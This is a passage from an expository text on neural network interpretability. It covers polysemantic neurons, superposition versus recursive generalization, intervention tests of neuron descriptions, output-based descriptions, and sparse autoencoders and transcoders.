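The texts with the highest activations are all about years, so an explainer model that receives only those texts will write "years". The neuron fires on three of the five topics, though, so if all five are equally common, the description has perfect precision but a recall of one third.

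The simulation score wouldn't reveal this. On these five texts, the correlation between the last two columns is 0.93, because the description is right about the strongest activation and the errors are small. That score would put the description in OpenAI's group of best descriptions, even though the test includes every topic and doesn't favour top examples. Huang and colleagues' audit would catch the error because its threshold is zero.

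In a model whose neurons can have negative activations, chess and tax law would move this neuron much further from zero than recipes and birdsong do. An accurate account would need one description for its positive activations and another for its negative ones.

Describing directions instead of neurons only partly solves the problem. It worked perfectly for the layer of years and prices in the first section, which had two features and two neurons. In the pentagon, the best direction for recipes gives 1.00 on recipes but still gives 0.31 on years and chess, and any weighted sum that removes both errors also loses recipes. A direction is a better unit than a neuron here, but a clean reading also requires something nonlinear, such as a threshold. Sparse autoencoders, the subject of a later section, are designed to learn both the directions and the filtering.

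### Mixed neurons without superposition

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating superposition and polysemanticity as synonyms. Superposition forces some neurons to be polysemantic, because if each neuron took part in only one feature, a layer could have no more features than neurons. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. In the layer of years and prices, both neurons respond to both features, although there are enough neurons to give each feature its own.

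A neuron could come to respond to unrelated things by accident. Training starts from random weights, so a neuron may initially be slightly useful for two unrelated features. Training could then strengthen both uses, even if another neuron was free to take over one. On this account, the mixture is real but serves no purpose, and a different random start would have produced a different mixture.

Some researchers doubt that MLP neurons are in superposition at all. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need to compress is much greater because the stream has fewer coordinates than an MLP layer has neurons. She also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved.

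Her fourth reason is that VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into components, finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If these components account for everything the layers compute, the layers are not short of neurons. But the count would also be low if VPD missed rare components.

### Cammarata's V-shapes

Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, misread the famous examples. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis. He co-wrote *Zoom In* and OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL, and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

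When he looked again at the images for the cat-and-car neuron, he concluded that it detects V-shapes. Cats' faces and the fronts of cars both have a pointed outline. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

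The neuron's responses to flames and pool tables are better evidence that it detects V-shapes than the similarity between cats and cars, which someone could have invented after the fact. The description "cat faces and car fronts" would give no reason to expect those responses. Cammarata counts more than a hundred such neurons in InceptionV1, each of which detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. He suggests trying to describe a neuron without using groups of nouns.

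He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one pattern and, during training, comes to respond to others, each close to something it already responds to. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is easy to follow, but someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

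Other neurons seem to respond to unrelated things only because the observer doesn't recognize what those things have in common. thezvi's blog post about the essay, *I Can See Everything*, reproduces Cammarata's example of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr". An explainer model that couldn't read the encoding would have reported two or three unrelated meanings.

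The same post reproduces his list of five possible reasons a neuron has no good explanation yet: bad tools, bad explanations made with those tools, bad learning by the network, recursive generalization, and superposition. He thinks superposition explains little or nothing.

### What would tell the accounts apart

Finding fewer mixed neurons in bigger models wouldn't show which account is right. More neurons reduce the need for superposition, but they also let one neuron for cars split into several for different kinds of car. The accounts make different predictions about other observations.

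| Observation | Superposition | Recursive generalization | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features share a neuron | Ones that rarely occur together, however unrelated | Related ones | Any |
| Training again from a different random start | Different combinations | Similar kinds of combination | Different combinations |
| Making the layer smaller | More unrelated features per neuron | Broader concepts | No clear change |
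| Making the layer larger than it needs to be | Unrelated mixtures disappear | Narrower concepts | Some unrelated mixtures remain |
| What later layers read | Combinations of neurons that isolate one feature | The neuron's output as it is | No clear prediction |

Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones had neurons for coarser concepts instead of mixtures of unrelated ones. After he improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer, compared with almost none in the original model.

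This is hard to explain if a shortage of neurons made each one respond to unrelated things, since the improved network had no more neurons. It fits his view that the original architecture learned badly in its later layers. But a language model has far more to represent than an image classifier, so superposition could be unnecessary in InceptionV1 and still occur in Llama.

Changing the architecture can also make neurons easier to interpret in language models. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises an experiment in which a different activation function raised the share of MLP neurons with a clear interpretation from 35% to 60% without reducing performance. But the new function may also have hidden other features by making neurons that were already hard to interpret even harder, in which case part of the gain came from shifting the problem to those neurons.

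Cammarata returns to the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In *Zoom In*, a car feature seemed to spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that nothing in the network uses that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit that spreads out a feature this way and then recovers it. This removes one of the best-known examples of superposition, but it can't rule out superposition in networks whose circuits nobody has traced.

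Superposition can also be tested by looking at a neuron's effect on the output. Since the activation only scales a neuron's output vector, a neuron that carried two unrelated features in superposition would contribute to both whenever it fired. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

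One neuron in layer 28 of an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B responds to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the fourth Gospel. The program is John the Ripper and the evangelist is John, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model's prediction toward "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't include the name. The neuron is polysemantic by the usual definition, because it responds to inputs with little in common, but its effect on the prediction is simple.

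The result is more direct evidence against superposition than a plausible theme among a neuron's inputs. But it can't distinguish recursive generalization from every kind of coincidence, because two groups of inputs might come to share an output word by chance.

### How many neurons have one meaning?

A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's range, so a neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles with one job each. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

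He has also gone back to GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that, with modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, compared with the 1.7% that he and OpenAI could interpret in 2023. The margin of error for a sample that size is only a few percentage points. But the two figures measure different things. The 1.7% matches the share of neurons whose descriptions explained more than half of the variance in their activations, and a neuron can have one main meaning without passing that test. thezvi objects on similar grounds to comparing the 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen.

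Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on whether weak activations are included. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He thinks the exact percentages matter less than why things share a neuron.

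That seems fair for someone who wants to know how networks learn, but it's less helpful to an auditor. Nanda worries that understanding part of a neuron's behaviour doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. If an auditor reads the explanation "the letters iy" and the neuron also fires on "do it yourself", the auditor's prediction is wrong whether the extra meaning came from generalization or arbitrary packing.

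Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) try to make the count less subjective in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's companion study. They trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later ones use its output, then group cases that work the same way into "modes". In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons have only one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest.

Comparing how the model handles two texts is a better guide to what the model is doing than comparing the texts themselves, but researchers still have to decide where one mode ends and the next begins. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one for "Colorado" with a rare "tornado" mode. The two words have similar endings, so even this mode could be an offshoot instead of an arbitrary pairing.

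### Several descriptions for one neuron

If the problem is that each neuron gets only one phrase, an obvious remedy is to allow several. Cammarata favours this for neurons with two or three meanings. He thinks those meanings share a neuron because the network treats them as similar. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates the multi-phrase approach for three open language models.

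The method collects the texts that most activate a neuron and has a language model list every plausible cue in them. It then splits this list into separate conditions and groups similar ones. For each group, another model writes a description, tests how well it predicts the neuron's activations, and revises it. The scores level off after about five revisions.

The table shows the range of scores across the four layers tested in each model. The scores are again correlations between predicted and real activations.

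| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Revision raised the scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Each neuron had the same number of descriptions before and after, so the gain comes from better wording for the same meanings, not from having several descriptions. OpenAI reported a similar gain when GPT-4 revised its single description of each neuron.

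The number of meanings may also be unreliable. Liu and colleagues tell the first model to keep every plausible cue, which favours a high count. The method lists "contextual causation" and "prepositional usage" as separate meanings of one neuron, but these might be two descriptions of the same sentences. Cammarata would probably merge many of the groups. The method could also miss the weaker meanings that the pentagon would produce, since it looks only at texts with high activations.

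Adding meanings to a description can lower its simulation score. In the pentagon, "years, recipes and birdsong" is a complete list of what makes neuron 1 fire, so its recall is 1, up from one third for "years" alone. But a reader who predicts an equal response to all three topics gets a correlation of 0.72, down from 0.93 with "years" alone. To do better, the reader needs to know that years activate the neuron about three times as strongly as either of the other topics. Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums of concepts include these relative strengths, which may be part of why their descriptions of image neurons did much better than single phrases.

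If a longer list of phrases predicted a neuron's activation better, that would support using English, but it wouldn't show that the neuron is a sensible unit, because enough phrases could also predict the activation along a random direction. The neuron's meanings also need to have something in common that the rest of the model uses. A list for the neuron in layer 28 might include password crackers, Gospels and many other subjects. "Adds the name John" is shorter and explains why they are on the same list.

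## Testing whether a description predicts what the model does

The description "adds the name John" predicts how the model's output would change if the neuron's activation were different, which a list of Gospels and password crackers doesn't. Testing such a prediction requires an intervention, in which researchers change an internal value while the model runs and see what happens to the output.

Woodward (1997), a philosopher of science, argues that an explanation should answer "what if things had been different" questions. An explanation of an electric field's strength, for example, should also show how the strength would change under other conditions. One such question about a neuron is what its activation would have been if the text had been different. The other is what the model would have predicted if the activation had been different. The description "days of the week" answers only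 the first.

### Encoded and used information

A model encodes a property if someone can read the property off its internal values. It uses the property if changing those values changes its predictions accordingly. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that a model can encode a property without using it.

They studied a multilingual version of BERT, which represents each word at each layer as a vector with 768 coordinates. They call these coordinates neurons, but these are not MLP neurons. They used three methods to rank the coordinates by their relevance to a grammatical property, such as tense. Then they changed the top-ranked coordinates and checked which word the model predicted. A successful change would turn "makes" into "made", altering the tense but keeping the verb.

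One ranking method picked the best small sets of coordinates for a probe, but its choices were less effective for changing the model's predictions. For English tense in layer 2, changing 150 coordinates chosen by this method produced the intended kind of change in 26% of predictions. A simpler method, which compares each coordinate's average value across tenses, reached 38% with 30 coordinates. The coordinates most informative to a probe are therefore not always the ones the model relies on.

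The result also depends on the type of intervention. For Spanish gender in layer 2, setting 50 chosen coordinates to zero caused errors in only 1% of predictions, and none changed only in gender. Shifting them towards their average values for the other gender caused errors in 49% of predictions, and 37% of predictions changed only in gender. If Antverg and Belinkov had only set the coordinates to zero, they might have concluded that the model doesn't use them. But the shifts were large, up to eight times the difference between the two averages, so they may exaggerate how much the coordinates matter in normal use.

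### Swapping one neuron's activation

Huang and colleagues avoid such extreme values by copying an activation from one text to another, which they call an interchange intervention. Suppose a neuron's description is "years". The test works as follows:

1. Run the model on a source text, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation on "2000". The model answers "2001".
2. Start running the model on a base text, "The year after 2023 is", which it would normally complete with "2024".
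3. When the model reaches the neuron, replace its activation on "2023" with the recorded one. Let the model compute everything else as usual.
4. Compare the answer with "2001".

| Answer after the swap | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 2001 | The neuron carries the year that the model uses for its answer |
| 2024 | The neuron makes no difference to the answer, at least by itself |
| Anything else | The neuron affects the answer, but not as predicted |

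Write $s$ for the source text, $b$ for the base text, and $z$ for the neuron's activation on the source. With $M$ for the model and $\tau$ for the step that reads its answer, the neuron passes on this pair of texts if

$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big),$$

where $a \leftarrow z$ means that $z$ replaces the neuron's activation. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs that pass. It is a demanding measure, because the model must give one particular new answer.

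The test checks whether the neuron is a mediator, a step through which the year in the text influences the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) notes that describing a mechanism often involves finding such steps between its input and output.

But a neuron can fail this test even if "years" describes its activations perfectly. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on every year and 0 on everything else, so the description has a precision and recall of 1. Swapping the neuron's activation between 2000 and 2023 would replace a 5 with a 5 and change nothing, so the neuron would fail. A fairer test for this neuron would copy an activation from a text that doesn't mention a year, such as "The year after college is". Huang and colleagues' definition allows such texts, but in their experiments both texts in a pair contained examples of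 the concept.

### Choosing neurons by their descriptions

Since many neurons have similar descriptions, Huang and colleagues also swapped sets of neurons at once. They designed two tasks for each of six families of concepts, which together cover the 27% of OpenAI's descriptions mentioned earlier.

| Concept | Share of descriptions | One of the tasks | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | "The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (" | 3.2 |
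| Verbs | 9% | "They play piano every day, so I believe last night they also" | played |
| Locations | 4% | "The capital of Canada is" | Ottawa |
| Names of people | 1% | "Alice didn't come because" | she |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | "Yesterday was Wednesday, February 1st 2020. Today is" | Thursday |
| Plurals | 0.1% | "The cats ran away because" | they |

The researchers used more than one task because neurons with the same vague description can do different things. For example, GPT-4 could describe both a first-layer neuron that detects numbers and a middle-layer neuron that compares them as "numerical values". For every task, the researchers checked that GPT-2 XL gave the right answer for at least 30 examples of the concept, then paired these examples at random to make 256 tests.

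They ranked the neurons in three ways and swapped the top 1%, then larger shares, up to the whole layer. The first ranking used GPT-4's descriptions and their scores. The second used the neurons' activations, favouring neurons that were active on examples of the concept and inactive on the other tokens in the test texts. The third was random.

Neurons chosen by their activations had far more effect than neurons chosen by their descriptions, which had about as much effect as random ones on most tasks. Only neurons described as responding to numbers had more effect than random ones, and they were still far behind those chosen by activation. Huang and colleagues conclude that someone using the descriptions to decide which weights to change would do about as well by picking neurons at random.

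They found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted. Swapping whole layers did change it as predicted, especially in the first layer, where the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. This narrows the search, but a layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, so 20% is still 1,280. In the middle and later layers, they had to swap several consecutive layers to see an effect.

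The comparison is a harder test of the descriptions than the audit of firing, which sampled only from the roughly 1,700 best-scoring ones. The six families contain about 80,000 descriptions, so at most about 2% can have scored that well. The rarest concepts also have too few matching descriptions for a fair test. If 0.1% of descriptions mention plurals, about six neurons per layer match, but the smallest set contains 64, so most of its members must have descriptions of something else. This shortage can't explain the results for verbs and locations, which have many more matching descriptions but still did no better than random.

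### What a null result can mean

Huang and colleagues take these results as evidence that single neurons are not the best unit for understanding what causes a model's behaviour. But swapping one neuron might have no effect for any of several reasons, which call for different follow-up tests.

| Possible reason | Follow-up test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The description is wrong about the neuron's effect | Force the neuron to a high value and see which tokens become more likely | A consistent effect that doesn't fit the description |
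| Other neurons do the same job | Swap the neuron together with others that are active on the same texts | No effect alone, but a large effect together |
| The task doesn't use the concept | Repeat the swap on other tasks that involve the concept | An effect on some of them |

Only redundancy is evidence against using the neuron as the unit. If the description is wrong, it needs to be replaced with a better one, and if the task doesn't use the concept, the test provides no evidence about the neuron.

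In the comparison between rankings, neurons chosen by their activations worked much better than those chosen by their descriptions, on the same tasks and in the same layers. The tasks must therefore have depended on some of the neurons, and the descriptions were a poor guide to which ones. The results for larger sets show that the tasks also depended on neurons acting together, which is a better argument against explaining them one at a time. But the experiment tested only neurons, so it can't show that a learned direction would have passed where a neuron failed.

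Neurons can also share an effect without being redundant. If ten neurons each contribute a tenth of the push towards "2001", swapping one of them leaves "2024" as the answer. Interchange intervention accuracy records this as a complete failure because it counts only the model's top answer. Measuring the change in probabilities would reveal the neuron's contribution.

For example, when Feucht and colleagues set two of the 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to zero, sums with the wrong parity became more likely. A test that recorded only the top answer could have missed this change.

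### Single neurons with known effects

The best-known single unit with a clear effect was found before transformers became standard. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon reviews. A recurrent network reads text in order and carries a summary of it forward. In this network, the summary was 4,096 numbers.

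One of the network's 4,096 units tracks whether a review is positive or negative. Radford and colleagues classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy using a single threshold on this unit alone. A classifier with access to all the units reached 92.88%. This shows only that the unit encodes sentiment, so they also held it at a fixed value while the network wrote new reviews. At 1, the network wrote positive reviews, such as one that began "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote negative ones. The negative reviews sometimes included positive sentences, and Radford and colleagues reported samples rather than a measured success rate.

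The sentiment unit shows that a single unit can control a high-level property of a network's output. It is weaker evidence about GPT-2 XL, which has a different architecture and was trained on much more varied text. Sentiment matters throughout a product review, so tracking it is unusually useful for a network trained only on reviews.

More recently, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several transformers, including GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B. These neurons make the model more or less confident in its prediction but rarely change which token it ranks first.

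They do this indirectly. Before the model turns its final vector into token scores, it rescales the vector to a standard size, a step called LayerNorm. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to a few directions in the vector that have almost no effect on the scores. Their output makes the vector longer, so LayerNorm shrinks it more, including the parts that do affect the scores.

Suppose the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a part of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length rises from 3 to 5. After rescaling, the first part is three fifths as large as it would have been without the neuron, and so are the differences between token scores. If the top token was 2 points ahead of its only serious rival, it is now 1.2 points ahead. It still ranks first, but its probability falls from 88% to 77%.

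Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by setting each neuron to its average activation, first normally and then with LayerNorm's scaling held fixed. For 100 random neurons, fixing the scaling did not significantly change the effect on the model's loss. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, it changed the effect substantially, in some cases removing most of it.

They then tested GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages, each repeated once. Models are usually very confident during a repetition because they can copy the earlier text. When they kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its first-pass average, the entropy of the model's predictions on the second pass fell by up to 70%. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, so this drop means the model became much more confident. The neuron acts as a hedge, slightly worsening predictions that are already right but reducing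 the penalty when the model is confidently wrong.

This is a large effect from a single neuron, and Huang and colleagues' accuracy measure would mostly miss it because the top token rarely changes. These examples show that some single neurons matter by themselves, but they don't show how many do, because Stolfo and colleagues looked specifically for neurons with unusual weights.

### Descriptions based on a neuron's output

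OpenAI gave GPT-4 no information about how a neuron affects the model's predictions, so unsurprisingly, GPT-4's descriptions predict those effects badly. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave the explainer model this information in two ways.

VocabProj, the one of their two methods that needs less compute, uses a neuron's output weights to rank all the tokens in the vocabulary, much as Geva and colleagues did. The ranking takes only one matrix multiplication. GPT-4o mini then writes a description from the 50 tokens that the neuron promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. The other method, TokenChange, intervenes in the model by forcing the neuron to a high activation on 32 random pieces of text. It then gives GPT-4o mini the tokens whose scores change most on average.

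Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with ones based on the texts that most activate the neuron. They used two tests:

- **Input test.** A language model writes five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the average activation is higher on the five that should.
- **Output test.** The explained model continues short openings such as "I think" with the neuron forced to a high activation. It does the same for two other random neurons. A judge model reads the description and picks the set of texts that matches it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

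They applied both tests to 2,560 MLP neurons in an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and to SAE features in several models. The table shows the share of descriptions that passed for the Llama neurons and for SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B.

| Basis of the description | Neurons, input test | Neurons, output test | SAE features, input test | SAE features, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
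| Top activating texts | 85.6% | 36.9% | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Top activating texts, Transluce's method | 89.8% | 39.0% | – | – |
| Output weights (VocabProj) | 71.2% | 45.8% | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| Measured changes in output (TokenChange) | 74.0% | 43.8% | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| All three kinds of evidence in one prompt | 86.2% | 41.8% | 66.6% | 64.9% |
| All three descriptions joined together | 84.9% | 44.6% | 57.7% | 66.9% |

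For neurons, descriptions based on activating texts did well on the input test but only slightly better than guessing on the output test. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that such descriptions are a poor guide to a neuron's effects, although this test used a different model, newer descriptions and a different kind of intervention. Transluce's more elaborate method improved the input result by about four points but the output result by only two.

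Output-based descriptions did better on the output test but still failed more than half the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which makes it hard to steer the model through them. The test is also noisy, and it forces a neuron to a high value on every token, which doesn't happen in normal use. The test therefore shows what the neuron can make the model do, while Huang and colleagues' swaps test what the neuron does at activations it actually reaches.

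Combining the evidence helped a lot with the SAE features. Giving the explainer all three kinds raised the input result by 10 points over activating texts alone, so knowing what a feature promotes can help predict what activates it. For neurons, no combination beat the best single method on either test. The two pairs of columns come from different models, so the table doesn't show whether features are easier to describe than neurons.

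### Why the two kinds of description can disagree

There is generally no reason for training to make a neuron's input weights match its output weights. Predicting the next token often requires them to differ, as in Geva and colleagues' neuron for "part", which responds to text that usually continues with that word.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and makes the model more likely to produce words about war. Each description is accurate but incomplete. Together they suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

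The researchers compared the two kinds of description for 100 SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, using only descriptions that had passed both tests.

| Relation between the descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| They say much the same thing | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output description is a more general version of the input description | 23% |
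| They have no clear connection | 13% |

The share of unrelated descriptions might be different in a random sample, since these had all passed both tests. Even in this sample, a feature's input description often left out something about its effect. If the same is true of neurons, a description can be right about what activates a neuron and still fail Huang and colleagues' intervention test. For example, the description "numbers" might be accurate for a neuron that fires on numbers and promotes units of measurement, but swapping the neuron's activation wouldn't make the model convert a different distance.

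Output descriptions can also help researchers find inputs that activate a feature when earlier searches have missed them. Some SAE features look "dead" because nothing in a large collection of text activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 such features, using the tokens that the feature affects and sentences based on its output descriptions. Of the features from the residual stream, 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9% of those from MLP layers. Some of these activations may be due to chance, because each feature was tested on so many prompts.

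Both output-based methods describe a unit through a list of tokens, so they work poorly for units whose effects don't correspond to particular words, such as entropy neurons. These neurons' output weights barely favour any token over another, so VocabProj would give the explainer almost no useful information. English can easily describe such a neuron, for example as "lowers the model's confidence when text repeats". But to write that description, an explainer would need to see how the whole distribution of predictions changes, and neither activating texts nor a list of promoted tokens would show this.

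## Learned features as a replacement for neurons

If a layer stores its features in superposition, each neuron takes part in many features, so even a perfect English description of one neuron would be a list of fragments of those features. Describing the features' directions instead would avoid this problem. The directions are not known in advance, so researchers train a second network to find them.

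Training language models whose neurons each have one meaning would be simpler. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Towards Monosemanticity* by letting very few neurons fire at once, in the extreme case only one. The neurons were still polysemantic, even though letting only one fire rules out superposition.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic explain the failure with a small example. Suppose a text has one of four equally common properties, each of which predicts a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on the first property, the model predicts that token correctly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on the first two properties, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training for good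 predictions therefore favours the neuron that fires on two properties. Bricken and colleagues left the model as it was and decomposed its activations after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns a layer's activation vector $\mathbf{a}$ into a longer list of numbers $\mathbf{f}$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $\mathbf{a}$ from that list:

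$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Each $f_i$ is the activation of one learned feature, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is that feature's direction, which always has length 1. The weights $W_e$, the constants $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$, and the directions all come from training, which minimises

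$$L = \lVert \mathbf{a}-\hat{\mathbf{a}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, so most entries of $\mathbf{f}$ end up at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the rule about length, training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

The earlier pentagon, with five topics stored in two dimensions, shows which codes get a low loss. Suppose an SAE has already learned the five directions, and its encoder multiplies the reading along each one by 1.45 and subtracts 0.45. A text about years then gives exactly 1 for years and 0 for the other four topics, and the decoder rebuilds the activation without error. Other codes would rebuild it too, and the table compares their losses with $\lambda = 0.1$.

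| Text about | Code | Squared error | Sum of activations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| years | years 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| years | recipes 1.62, birdsong 1.62 | 0 | 3.24 | 0.32 |
| years | all zeros | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| years and chess | years 1, chess 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| years and chess | recipes 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.06 |

For the text about years, the sparsest of these codes is the correct one. For the text about years and chess, the sparsest is wrong, because the two topics together again look like recipes. Such coincidences should be much rarer in a real layer, which has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. But the loss only measures how accurately and how sparsely the SAE rebuilds the activation, not whether the model itself uses the directions.

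Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations, setting the rest to zero. Researchers call this design TopK.

Bricken and colleagues avoided stronger algorithms for the same problem, partly because a strong enough algorithm might recover features that the model itself can't extract from its activations. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as an MLP layer, so the model could probably extract any feature that the encoder can.

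### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation vector but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder imitates the computation. It receives the MLP layer's input $\mathbf{x}$ and learns to predict the layer's output through a sparse code:

$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

This is almost the formula for the MLP layer, with learned features in place of neurons. A transcoder is effectively a wider MLP layer in which far fewer units fire. Each feature has input weights, which show what activates it, and a direction, which shows what it adds to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore follow a chain of features from one layer to the next, which is harder with an SAE because the layer's nonlinearity lies in between. However, a transcoder can learn to produce the right outputs through a different computation from the original layer's.

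*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) concludes that transcoders are better than sparse autoencoders for finding features that people can interpret.

### Are learned features easier to describe than neurons?

Bills and colleagues looked for better directions before SAEs were in wide use. They started with a random direction in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL and had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations. Then they adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with the simulated ones, and repeated the cycle. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting average score of 0.718 is higher than the scores of about 98.5% of neurons.

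This result is weaker support for replacing neurons with directions than it looks, because the search optimised the same score used to judge its results. Once GPT-4 has named a concept, the next step adjusts the direction to track that concept more closely, even if the model never uses the direction. The experiment does show that a layer contains easily described directions that a neuron-by-neuron search would miss.

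SAEs are trained without descriptions, so their features provide a fairer test. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw samples from the whole range of activations, because top examples alone can make a unit look more interpretable than it is, and he rated 412 activation intervals in total. The rubric covered his confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and whether the activations and output weights agreed with it. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The researchers considered a score above 8 quite interpretable, while a 0 meant that he couldn't form any hypothesis.

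Claude, a language model, got similar results. It described each unit from its activations, then used the description to judge which tokens the unit makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

One feature responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are Arabic, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. Switching the feature off makes the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Someone who looked only at neurons would be unlikely to notice that the model treats Arabic separately.

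These differences are large, but they come from one rater, who was also a co-author, and from a tiny model whose 512 neurons may each represent more features than a large model's neurons do. Later comparisons are closer. *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions*, an informal test of OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small, compared the 25 features and 25 neurons that responded most strongly to a passage about the *Odyssey*. All 25 features had top examples that matched the passage, compared with four of the neurons. However, 22 of the features came from the first layer. The features got worse in later layers, and the neurons did reasonably well by comparison in layers 6 to 9.

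Ye and colleagues put neurons and SAE features through the same tests and concluded that neurons are nearly as interpretable. In Puri and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 2B, features were purer than neurons, but it was harder to write text that activated them from their descriptions. (The next section covers direct contests between transcoders and neurons from 2026.)

### Splitting and absorption

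A feature can be easy to describe without being a unit of the model. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models consist of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". If features were units of the model, the size of the dictionary shouldn't matter much, as long as it had room for all of them.

The size of the dictionary strongly affects which features it contains. For the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 features has one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 has three, and one of 16,384 has many more. In an even larger dictionary, over a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Researchers call this feature splitting. Features in a small dictionary can also merge in a larger one, so they don't form a neat tree.

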